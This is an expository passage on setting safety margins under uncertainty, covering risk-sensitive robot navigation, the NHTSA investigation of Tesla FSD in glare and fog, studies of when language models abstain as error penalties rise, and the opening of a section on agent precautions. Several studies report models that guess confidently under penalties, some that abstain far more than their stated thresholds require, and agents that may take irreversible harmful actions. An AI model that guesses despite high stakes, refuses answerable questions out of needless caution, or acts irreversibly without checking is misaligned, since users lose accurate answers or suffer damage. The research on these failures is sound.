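In Groom and colleagues' system, a person or a separate planner supplies the risk setting. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, had earlier built a wheeled robot that works the same way. They tested it in 50 new simulated environments with two limited sensors. One had only a narrow forward view, and the other covered all directions but kept only one reading in ten. The table gives the average number of collisions per episode of 1,000 steps.

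| Agent | Narrow view | Sparse view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Ordinary critic, collision penalty doubled | 1.58 | 0.81 |
| Distributional critic, CVaR level 1 (risk-neutral) | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Level 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Level 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Level 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Lower levels mostly led to fewer collisions. Part of the improvement over the ordinary critic was already present at the risk-neutral level, so that part has another cause. In the narrow view, lowering the level from 0.5 to 0.25 brought no further benefit and reduced the average reward from 451 to 404.

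At a level of 0.25, the robot had 3.5 times as many collisions under the narrow view as under the sparse one. An operator therefore can't set a collision rate by choosing 0.25, unlike a structural engineer, who sets a probability of failure by choosing a reliability index.

Choi and colleagues also drove a physical robot along a 53.7 m office course, once in each direction per setting. The ordinary agent had five collisions in total, while the distributional agent had none at 0.25 and one at 0.75. Two runs per setting are too few to tell whether 0.25 is safer than 0.75.

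Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best level of risk aversion also depends on the task. They disturbed the movements of simulated walking robots. Training to maximize the average of the worst 90% of outcomes produced the most robust policy for one robot, while using the worst half produced the most robust policy for another.

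### Setting it from a sensor or an uncertainty estimate

A designer can instead write a rule that adjusts the risk level as the robot moves. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, compared several such rules in simulation. A boat had to avoid obstacles in currents it could not sense, and an indoor drone had four single-beam range sensors.

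One rule lowers the CVaR level as the nearest obstacle gets closer. Another, which Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, developed for a very small drone, follows the variance in the lower tail of the critic's predicted returns. Zhang, Chang and colleagues' own rule considers every set of quantile weights close to equal weighting and judges each action by the least favourable set:

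$$Q_\rho = \min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \ln(K w_k) \le \rho$$

The weights add up to 1, and the designer chooses $\rho$, which limits how unequal they can be. The table gives results for agents that Zhang, Chang and colleagues trained with varied quantile weights. The boat results are for the hardest setting, and leaving the permitted area counts as a collision.

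| How the risk level is set | Boat: success | Boat: collision | Drone: success | Drone: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at worst quarter | 8.7% | 90.7% | – | – |
| Fixed at worst half | 82.7% | 17.3% | – | – |
| Risk-neutral | 82.7% | 18.0% | 84.0% | 7.5% |
| Distance to obstacle | 80.0% | 20.0% | 75.7% | 5.2% |
| Variance in lower tail | 72.0% | 26.7% | 84.0% | 7.3% |
| Least favourable weights | 86.7% | 13.3% | 84.3% | 7.0% |

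The most cautious fixed level was by far the most dangerous for the boat. Zhang, Chang and colleagues attribute this to the agent discarding three quarters of the predicted outcomes. In the easiest setting, the few successful runs at this level took 146 seconds on average, compared with 34 for the risk-neutral agent. The boat may have delayed approaching its goal until it hit something or left the area.

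With the distance rule, the drone had its lowest collision rate but failed to reach the goal in more runs. The rule responds to how close a hazard appears to be, not to how uncertain the sensors are. If a sensor misses an obstacle completely, the rule selects its least cautious setting, as it would in open space.

Choosing the least favourable weights did best for the boat, but its lead over the fixed worst-half level was 6 of 150 test layouts, which could be chance. The rule is also much milder than it sounds. For the boat, $\rho$ was 0.005, so a 5% chance of collision counts as about 7.3%, whereas CVaR at the worst quarter would count it as 20%. For the drone, $\rho$ was 0.0001, so 5% counts as about 5.3%, and the results were, unsurprisingly, almost the same as the risk-neutral agent's. People chose both values using separate validation scenarios and then kept them fixed.

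Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao (2025), in *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, used estimated uncertainty during training to teach a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs. They measured uncertainty as the coefficient of variation $V$ of the predicted returns, the same ratio of standard deviation to mean that structural engineers use for materials. With their chosen settings, the Wang shift at training step $t$ of $T$ is

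$$\eta_t = 0.2\,e^{-(t/T)/V_t} - 0.2.$$

At the end of training, the shift is about −0.17 if $V$ is 0.5 and −0.08 if $V$ is 2. Higher uncertainty therefore makes the objective less risk-seeking but never risk-averse, because the shift never rises above zero. Training this way earned more total reward than training with a fixed risk-neutral, risk-averse or risk-seeking objective, and the policy worked on a physical robot that pushed a cart and carried loads. However, $V$ is an average over many states and the adjustment ends with training, so it doesn't make the trained robot more careful when its sensors get worse.

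Zeng and Dixit train several policies at different risk levels and let the robot try them, instead of estimating uncertainty at run time. They argue that any risk level chosen in advance is likely to be wrong for an unknown environment. A selection rule favours policies with high returns and those it has tried too little to judge. On new terrain, it settled on the best policy within two minutes. This is practical for a robot that can survive a few stumbles, but not for a car, which could crash while trying the wrong risk level in fog.

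### From a target failure rate to a risk level

None of these methods derives its risk level from a failure rate that someone has judged acceptable, as a code committee does when it sets a target reliability. For the robot arm, the calculation is short. To hold the reliability index at a target $\beta_t$, the CVaR level has to be

$$\alpha = \frac{C\,\varphi(\beta_t)}{c\,\sigma}.$$

With the Eurocodes' target of 3.8, or about one failure in 14,000, the level is 0.29 for a sensor error of 1 cm, 0.15 for 2 cm and 0.06 for 5 cm. A fixed level can't keep the failure rate constant when the sensor error changes. To adjust the level correctly, the robot needs a current estimate of that error, and someone still has to choose the target. Zeng and Dixit select the level that earns the most reward, so whoever set the penalty for a fall in the reward function makes that choice.

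The critic also needs enough resolution to represent rare failures. With 200 equally weighted quantiles, it can't represent a failure rate much below one in 200, so its predictions would omit failures that occur at a rate of one in 14,000, except in the few states where a collision has become much more likely.

### Outcomes the critic has never met

CVaR at a level of 0.1 is the lowest average return possible if each outcome could be up to ten times as likely as the critic predicts. It can therefore protect against some model error, such as when the critic predicts a 1% chance of a fall and the true chance is 5%. But neither CVaR nor the Wang measure can raise a predicted probability of zero. If the critic has learned only from 30 mm pillars and predicts no collisions at the arm's usual clearance, neither measure will make the arm keep further from a 55 mm pillar.

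Return distributions mainly describe randomness present in training, such as the wandering cylinder. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the critic's distribution assumes all uncertainty is of this aleatoric kind, and that real-world use will also require aversion to epistemic uncertainty.

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty and adjusts the agent's attitude to epistemic risk during training. A trained robot would need a similar estimate during operation. If that estimate came from disagreement among several critics, they could all be wrong in the same way, as the members of any ensemble can.

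## Driving systems in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises, and it uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. A separate program, the degradation detection system, makes a limited estimate of how well the cameras are working and alerts the driver when the camera view is poor. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether this arrangement works in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

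### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) briefly describes the four crashes that led to the investigation. In each one, a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis. The case now covered about 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. NHTSA now counted nine crashes, still with one death, and planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage typically takes up to 18 months and usually comes just before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

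NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also gave no alert or gave one too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

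When a driving system fails to detect a vehicle, a dangerous road can look empty. This happened to Grabowsky and colleagues' simulated cars, which then braked less. Whether the Teslas behaved the same way can't be determined from NHTSA's summary, because it gives no speeds.

Tesla built the degradation detector when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it told NHTSA about the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though an earlier warning would not necessarily have prevented a collision. NHTSA says its concern extends to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

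### Why there is no crash rate for fog

The nine crashes should be divided by the distance FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, rather than by the 3.2 million vehicles. Nobody outside Tesla seems to know that distance, and Tesla may not know it either. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of FSD safety figures, Tesla says that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, road surface or lighting, because it can't currently sort its fleet data by all such conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but even a complete answer would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

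The count of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing when a crash destroys the equipment that transmits the car's data. The most severe crashes may therefore be the most likely to be missing from the count.

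The sample is also biased in the other direction, because NHTSA looked only at crashes. Its evidence leaves out every foggy drive on which the detector gave a timely warning or the car slowed down by itself. The investigation therefore shows that the safeguard can fail under ordinary conditions, but not how often it fails or whether a human driver would have crashed less.

The crashes also are not a test of a single learned policy, because the investigation covers every version of FSD, and NHTSA has had to ask which version each car was running.

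### Caution that depends on a warning

In 2024 NHTSA described the possible defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which would include driving too fast. In 2026 it instead described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Under the 2026 description, a car could hold its speed in thick fog without being considered defective, as long as it alerted the driver in time.

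Separating the detector from the driving policy lets engineers measure how often the detector misses fog, much as they measure a sensor's position error before adding that error to the distance kept between a robot and a person. The driving policy then doesn't have to learn caution from its reward or its demonstrators. But a warning doesn't increase the car's safety margin until the driver acts on it.

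A standard stopping-distance calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance $D$. The car travels at speed $v$ for a reaction time $t$ and then brakes at a constant rate $a$. It stops in time if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D.$$

The table gives the highest safe speed if the car brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. I assumed that the car's system reacts in 0.5 s and that a driver who has only been supervising needs 2.5 s to recognise the danger and brake.

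| Obstacle visible at | Car brakes by itself | Driver has to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 142 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 25 m | 52 km/h | 28 km/h |

The margin in each column is adaptive, because the safe speed falls as visibility gets shorter. A car that relies on its driver to brake in poor visibility has to go slower than one that can brake by itself. At 100 km/h with 50 m of visibility, a driver who takes 2.5 s to start braking hits the obstacle at full speed, because the car travels 69 m in that time. An earlier alert could shorten the delay by getting the driver's attention before the obstacle appears, but an alert one second before impact is almost useless.

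The detector also has the usual weaknesses of a trained system. If its training set contained few dust storms, for example, it may work as poorly in one as the driving policy does. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which are apparently an older and a newer version of the detector. The agency asks how large their training sets were, how many examples of fog, glare and dust they contained, and where Tesla set the threshold for triggering.

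Drivers also have to notice the alert and believe that it matters. According to the same letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. NHTSA also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", posted in reply to a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene.

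### Braking for nothing

A more sensitive detector would give more warnings, but many of them would be false. Suppose the cameras are impaired during 1% of driving time, and a detector catches 90% of the impaired minutes but also raises an alarm in 5% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Now suppose its designers raise the threshold, which cuts false alarms to 0.5% of clear minutes but also lowers the share of impaired minutes it catches to 60%. More than half of the alarms are now real, and drivers will be much happier with the system, but it misses 40 impaired minutes instead of 10.

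Tesla has had trouble with needless caution too. In 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected slowing that covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency closed it on 2 July 2026, the date of its letter about poor visibility. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) lists 300 reports when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closing date. In early 2022 Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem.

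NHTSA's second reason for closing the case was that it had found little demonstrated hazard. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the slowing did not bring the vehicle behind close enough to cause a collision. Comparing this outcome with a fatal crash suggests that a driving system should accept a fair number of needless slowdowns to avoid one missed obstacle. The comparison has limits, because the drivers behind those cars could presumably see them in most cases, and a car that brakes suddenly in dense fog may endanger the driver behind it. Slowing gradually as the view worsens avoids much of this risk.

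It also remains unclear whether Tesla's fixes for false braking have made its cars slower to react to real hazards. NHTSA asked Tesla about this, requesting the counts of correct and mistaken detections, and any trade-off Tesla had observed, for every FSD update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility.

### What NHTSA asked in July, and what followed

Several other questions in the July letter would help to answer whether the car's margin widens with its uncertainty:

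- How far away can FSD detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare?
- How long does it take to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage?
- Does the car brake or slow down before it hands over control?
- How fast was each car going when it crashed, and how long before that did the last visibility alert appear?

The answers to the first and last of these questions would allow each crash to be checked against a table like the one above. If a car was travelling at 110 km/h and could detect objects only 50 m away, it was going too fast regardless of what the detector did.

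The agency also asked for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. It asked for test results on "direct photon-counting" as well, a technique that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on speed at impact, driver alerts and the trade-off with false braking. Answers about detection distance and slowing before a handover were still due in August. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public version of Tesla's answers and no recall over visibility.

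### Whether newer versions slow down in bad weather

Some versions of FSD reduce speed in bad weather, at least sometimes. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025) describes a tester's video of a drive in a downpour. The car capped its maximum speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions, but it did not show the "FSD degraded" warning. This is a single drive reported by an enthusiast site, but it suggests that the speed cap and the warning can operate separately, so a missing warning doesn't prove that the car isn't adjusting for the weather.

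Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026. TecStudio's *Tesla começa a liberar FSD v15 com foco em placas, buracos* (2026) lists the release notes, which include avoidance of deep standing water and revised speed control for bad weather, school zones and each driver profile. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes the weather change as choosing "more appropriate speeds", which presumably means lower speeds in most cases. The version was then still reaching early-access users, and neither article gives measured speeds in rain or fog.

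Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, where a driver has to step in to prevent something serious. It has not published the old or new rate. Anderson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, notes that the company has not explained how it calculated the figure. Even a sound figure would be an average over all driving, which could improve greatly without any improvement in fog.

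The driver still has some influence over the car's safety margin. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*, a copy of release notes from earlier in 2026, the steering wheel's scroll control now selects a speed profile instead of an exact offset for the maximum speed. A driver who wants more room in fog can pick a slower profile. TecStudio reports that version 15 relaxes its monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster profiles. If so, the car requires less attention from drivers at speeds that leave them less time to react.

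A car that misses a sign can also drive at the wrong speed without showing any uncertainty. In September 2026 the Belgian non-profit Johanna.be published a test of version 14, in which the car broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones it drove through and averaged 44 km/h in those zones. In most of them, its screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, so the car had evidently failed to read the sign and followed the wrong limit. Tesla lists better sign detection among the changes in version 15. This would correct that error, but it would not make the car more careful about the signs it still misses.

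A system that detects poor visibility and alerts the driver is not enough when the car has no driver. Anderson reports that Tesla describes the version 15 network as unified with the one in its Robotaxi service. A robotaxi that detects fog has to slow down, pull over or refuse the trip by itself. Waymo's cars had a similar problem at dark traffic signals in San Francisco, where their requests for confirmation added to the congestion. Fog can cover a whole city at once, and a fleet that stops wherever its camera perception is uncertain could block the same streets.

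## Whether language models answer less often when errors cost more

A language model can abstain when it is unsure, much as a car can slow down when it can't see well. Researchers can easily test whether a model abstains more when the stakes are higher by stating the penalty for a mistake, raising it and counting how often the model abstains.

### The confidence an answer needs

The threshold in the test by Wang and colleagues, where a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0, follows from the expected score of an answer that is right with probability $c$:

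$$c - (1-c)\lambda > 0 \quad \text{when} \quad c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Highest acceptable risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Any |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

This threshold is a safety margin that depends only on how harmful an error would be. Similarly, ISO 2394 sets a stricter reliability target for structures whose failure would do more harm. A penalty of 99 might suit advice on a drug dose or an irreversible action by an agent.

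*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for a threshold $\tau$, in which a right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$. At a threshold of 85%, these amounts are 0.15 and 0.85. This rule gives the model an incentive to abstain when unsure, but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right accurately.

How much more often a model should abstain as the penalty rises depends on how its confidence varies across questions. Suppose a model is 95% confident in 40 answers, 70% confident in another 40 and 30% confident in the remaining 20. It should answer 80 questions at a penalty of 1, 40 at a penalty of 9 and none at 99. A model whose confidence was always either 0% or 100% could abstain equally often at every penalty and still follow the rule.

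### Ten models under rising penalties

Wang and colleagues ran their test, RiskEval, on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They used expert-level academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The prompt gave the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100, and asked for a numerical confidence. It did not give the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

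The models' average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be wrong. But they should have abstained more often, and their rate of abstention stayed nearly constant. An extra instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had withheld its answers whenever the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows results for five of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by $1+\lambda$, so a model that never answers scores 0 and one that is always wrong scores close to −1. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

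| Model | HLE: calibration error | HLE: own decisions | HLE: outside threshold | GPQA: calibration error | GPQA: own decisions | GPQA: outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.48 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
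| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 | 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-mini's score of −0.54 means it answered more than half of the HLE questions incorrectly, at error penalties where it should have answered only if its confidence was at least 91%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The HLE results support this only weakly, because calibration error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models. Even with the outside threshold, no model scored better than it would have by never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest, mainly because its average stated confidence was only 51%, so the threshold blocked almost all its answers.

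The GPQA results are better evidence for the claim. Four of the five models in the table had calibration errors below 0.1 on GPQA, but they still scored lower than they would have by following the threshold. At high penalties, GPT-5-mini made the decision implied by its stated confidence in only 16% of cases.

### Larger models that respond to the stakes

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that four larger models did answer less often when the scoring favored abstaining. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and gave partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Both methods can set the same confidence threshold. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, as it should when a right answer earns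 1 point and an error loses 3. Unlike the RiskEval prompt, theirs stated the threshold explicitly.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores at a penalty of 1. The last column gives scores when a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check works like measuring disagreement within an ensemble.

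| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, so the extra abstentions helped. But the models still didn't abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by answering no questions at all.

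These results contradict the claim that language models ignore stakes altogether. The two experiments used different models, questions and prompts, so they don't show which of these differences affected the results. Kalai and colleagues ran their experiment in February 2026, and newer versions of all four models may behave differently.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also found that a model responded to thresholds, but with the opposite error. They gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and told it to ask a better-informed model for help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o asked for help more often as the threshold rose, and more often on questions where its confidence had been low in an earlier run. They measured that earlier confidence by the probabilities GPT-4o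 assigned to the answers, corrected for overconfidence.

When GPT-4o's confidence was $c$ percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about $1.8c - 98$ percent. At 80% confidence, this threshold is only 46%, although GPT-4o was instructed to answer at any threshold below 80%. It was therefore much too cautious. The offer of help may have contributed, since abstaining did not leave the question unanswered.

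Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence directly influences the decision to answer or abstain. They shifted the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, along a direction that separates high from low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. But the threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma 3 responded reliably only after they reworded the prompt.

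### Abstaining because of the wording

A model can abstain often without responding to the stakes. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using the rule from Kalai and colleagues on twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). In half the conditions, Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

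| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. The models kept a nearly fixed safety margin, whose size depended on the wording of the prompt. An evaluator who used only the prompt with the line, at a single threshold, could easily conclude that these models are very careful.

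The flat answer rate with the line could fit the rule if the models thought nearly all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right. Moon checked this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and adjusting the resulting probabilities against known answers. By that measure, the models should have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, but they answered only 7%.

Without the line, models declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions. These decisions are inconsistent if a model's belief about the answer stayed fixed, but the stated threshold might itself have changed that belief.

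Moon also told models the probability that their answers were right. A model told 70%, for example, should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 1 is perfect rule-following and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the small models averaged 0.04. Two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But being able to compare two numbers was evidently not enough for these two models to follow the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

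Some tests measure whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. One is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. According to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on such questions. A model could learn to recognise them without learning to decline answerable questions when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when unsure partly because popular benchmarks penalise uncertain responses, and they called for changes to the scoring. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

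The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. When the prompt instructed both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower rank was not due to less knowledge. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

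The argument matches what happens to a robot arm whose reward barely penalises collisions. It explains why guessing improves a model's score, but not how much of the model's guessing comes from grading. Experiments that train models under different penalties provide more direct evidence. Moon cites one by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which models each trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied outside the model. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Training may therefore teach a fixed margin more easily than one that changes with the penalty.

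Moon's own training runs suggest the same thing. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained with thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% of questions answered at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The caution was still fragile, because adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer 93% of questions.

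### Training on confidence as well as correctness

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$, with the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. For an answer with a 60% chance, claiming 60% earns 0.36 on average and claiming 100% earns 0.20. An ordinary reward for correctness would pay 0.60 whatever the model claimed.

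Some scoring rules for confidence don't work here because they can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than a real attempt. Under the common logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, even if the model reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

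| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term nearly eliminated calibration error on the familiar task with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other tasks, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than no training, while the combined reward halved the error.

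An error of 0.21 is still large when the penalty for mistakes is high. If a model were right only 70% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, each such answer would lose 2 points on average at a penalty of 9. The reward also doesn't account for stakes or include an option to abstain. It can improve the confidence estimates that a threshold relies on, but someone still has to set the threshold and make the model follow it.

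### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence also may not mainly be an estimate of whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them that they could later abstain. The models then decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

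The confidence that models stated on a ten-step verbal scale was a better predictor of whether they answered than of whether their answers were right. On the standard measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across four models and two question sets. Confidence taken from the probabilities of the answers themselves mostly showed no such gap, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. When Kumaran statistically removed what the two measures had in common, what remained of stated confidence still predicted whether models answered but was almost useless for predicting correctness. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models.

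This does not necessarily conflict with RiskEval, where decisions did not follow stated confidence, because Kumaran compared different questions under the same stakes, whereas Wang and colleagues raised the stakes. A model could adapt to its uncertainty by declining the answers it is least confident about, yet fail the stakes test by using the same cut-off whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 100.

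Kumaran's result also limits what an outside threshold can achieve. If a model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, a program that applies a threshold to that confidence still relies partly on the judgement it was meant to replace.

Moon's adjusted probabilities avoid some of this problem, but the adjustment requires suitable questions with known answers. When Moon adjusted the probabilities with labels from the same questions, applying a 50% threshold outside the model scored higher than the "I abstain" prompt for all twelve small models. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. With the two sets swapped, the procedure was too cautious, though at a 50% threshold it still scored higher than the prompt.

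## Whether language model agents hold back before acting

Language model agents run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments, so their mistakes can destroy things outside the conversation, which a wrong answer alone cannot do. They also have more ways to be careful than a model that can only answer or abstain.

### What an agent perceives

An agent learns about the state of a computer from file listings, screenshots, command output and the user's instruction, and each of these can mislead it. A file listing goes out of date when another program changes the folder. A screenshot leaves out anything below the edge of the window. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* warns that the model can misread a web page and click the wrong button, or take an irreversible action that harms the user. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds cases where an action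 produces no clear success message, so the agent can't tell whether it worked.

The instruction can also be ambiguous. If a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus and the firm employs two Sarahs, the agent can't determine which one to pay, even with perfect access to the payroll records.

A robot's safety margin is usually a distance, while a language model agent's is the set of precautions it takes before committing to an action. The agent can check the state again, make a backup, choose a reversible action, ask the user, or stop. Some developers build in some of these precautions. For example, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an agent that views the screen, uses a mouse and keyboard, and asks for confirmation before critical actions.

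### How much checking a deletion deserves

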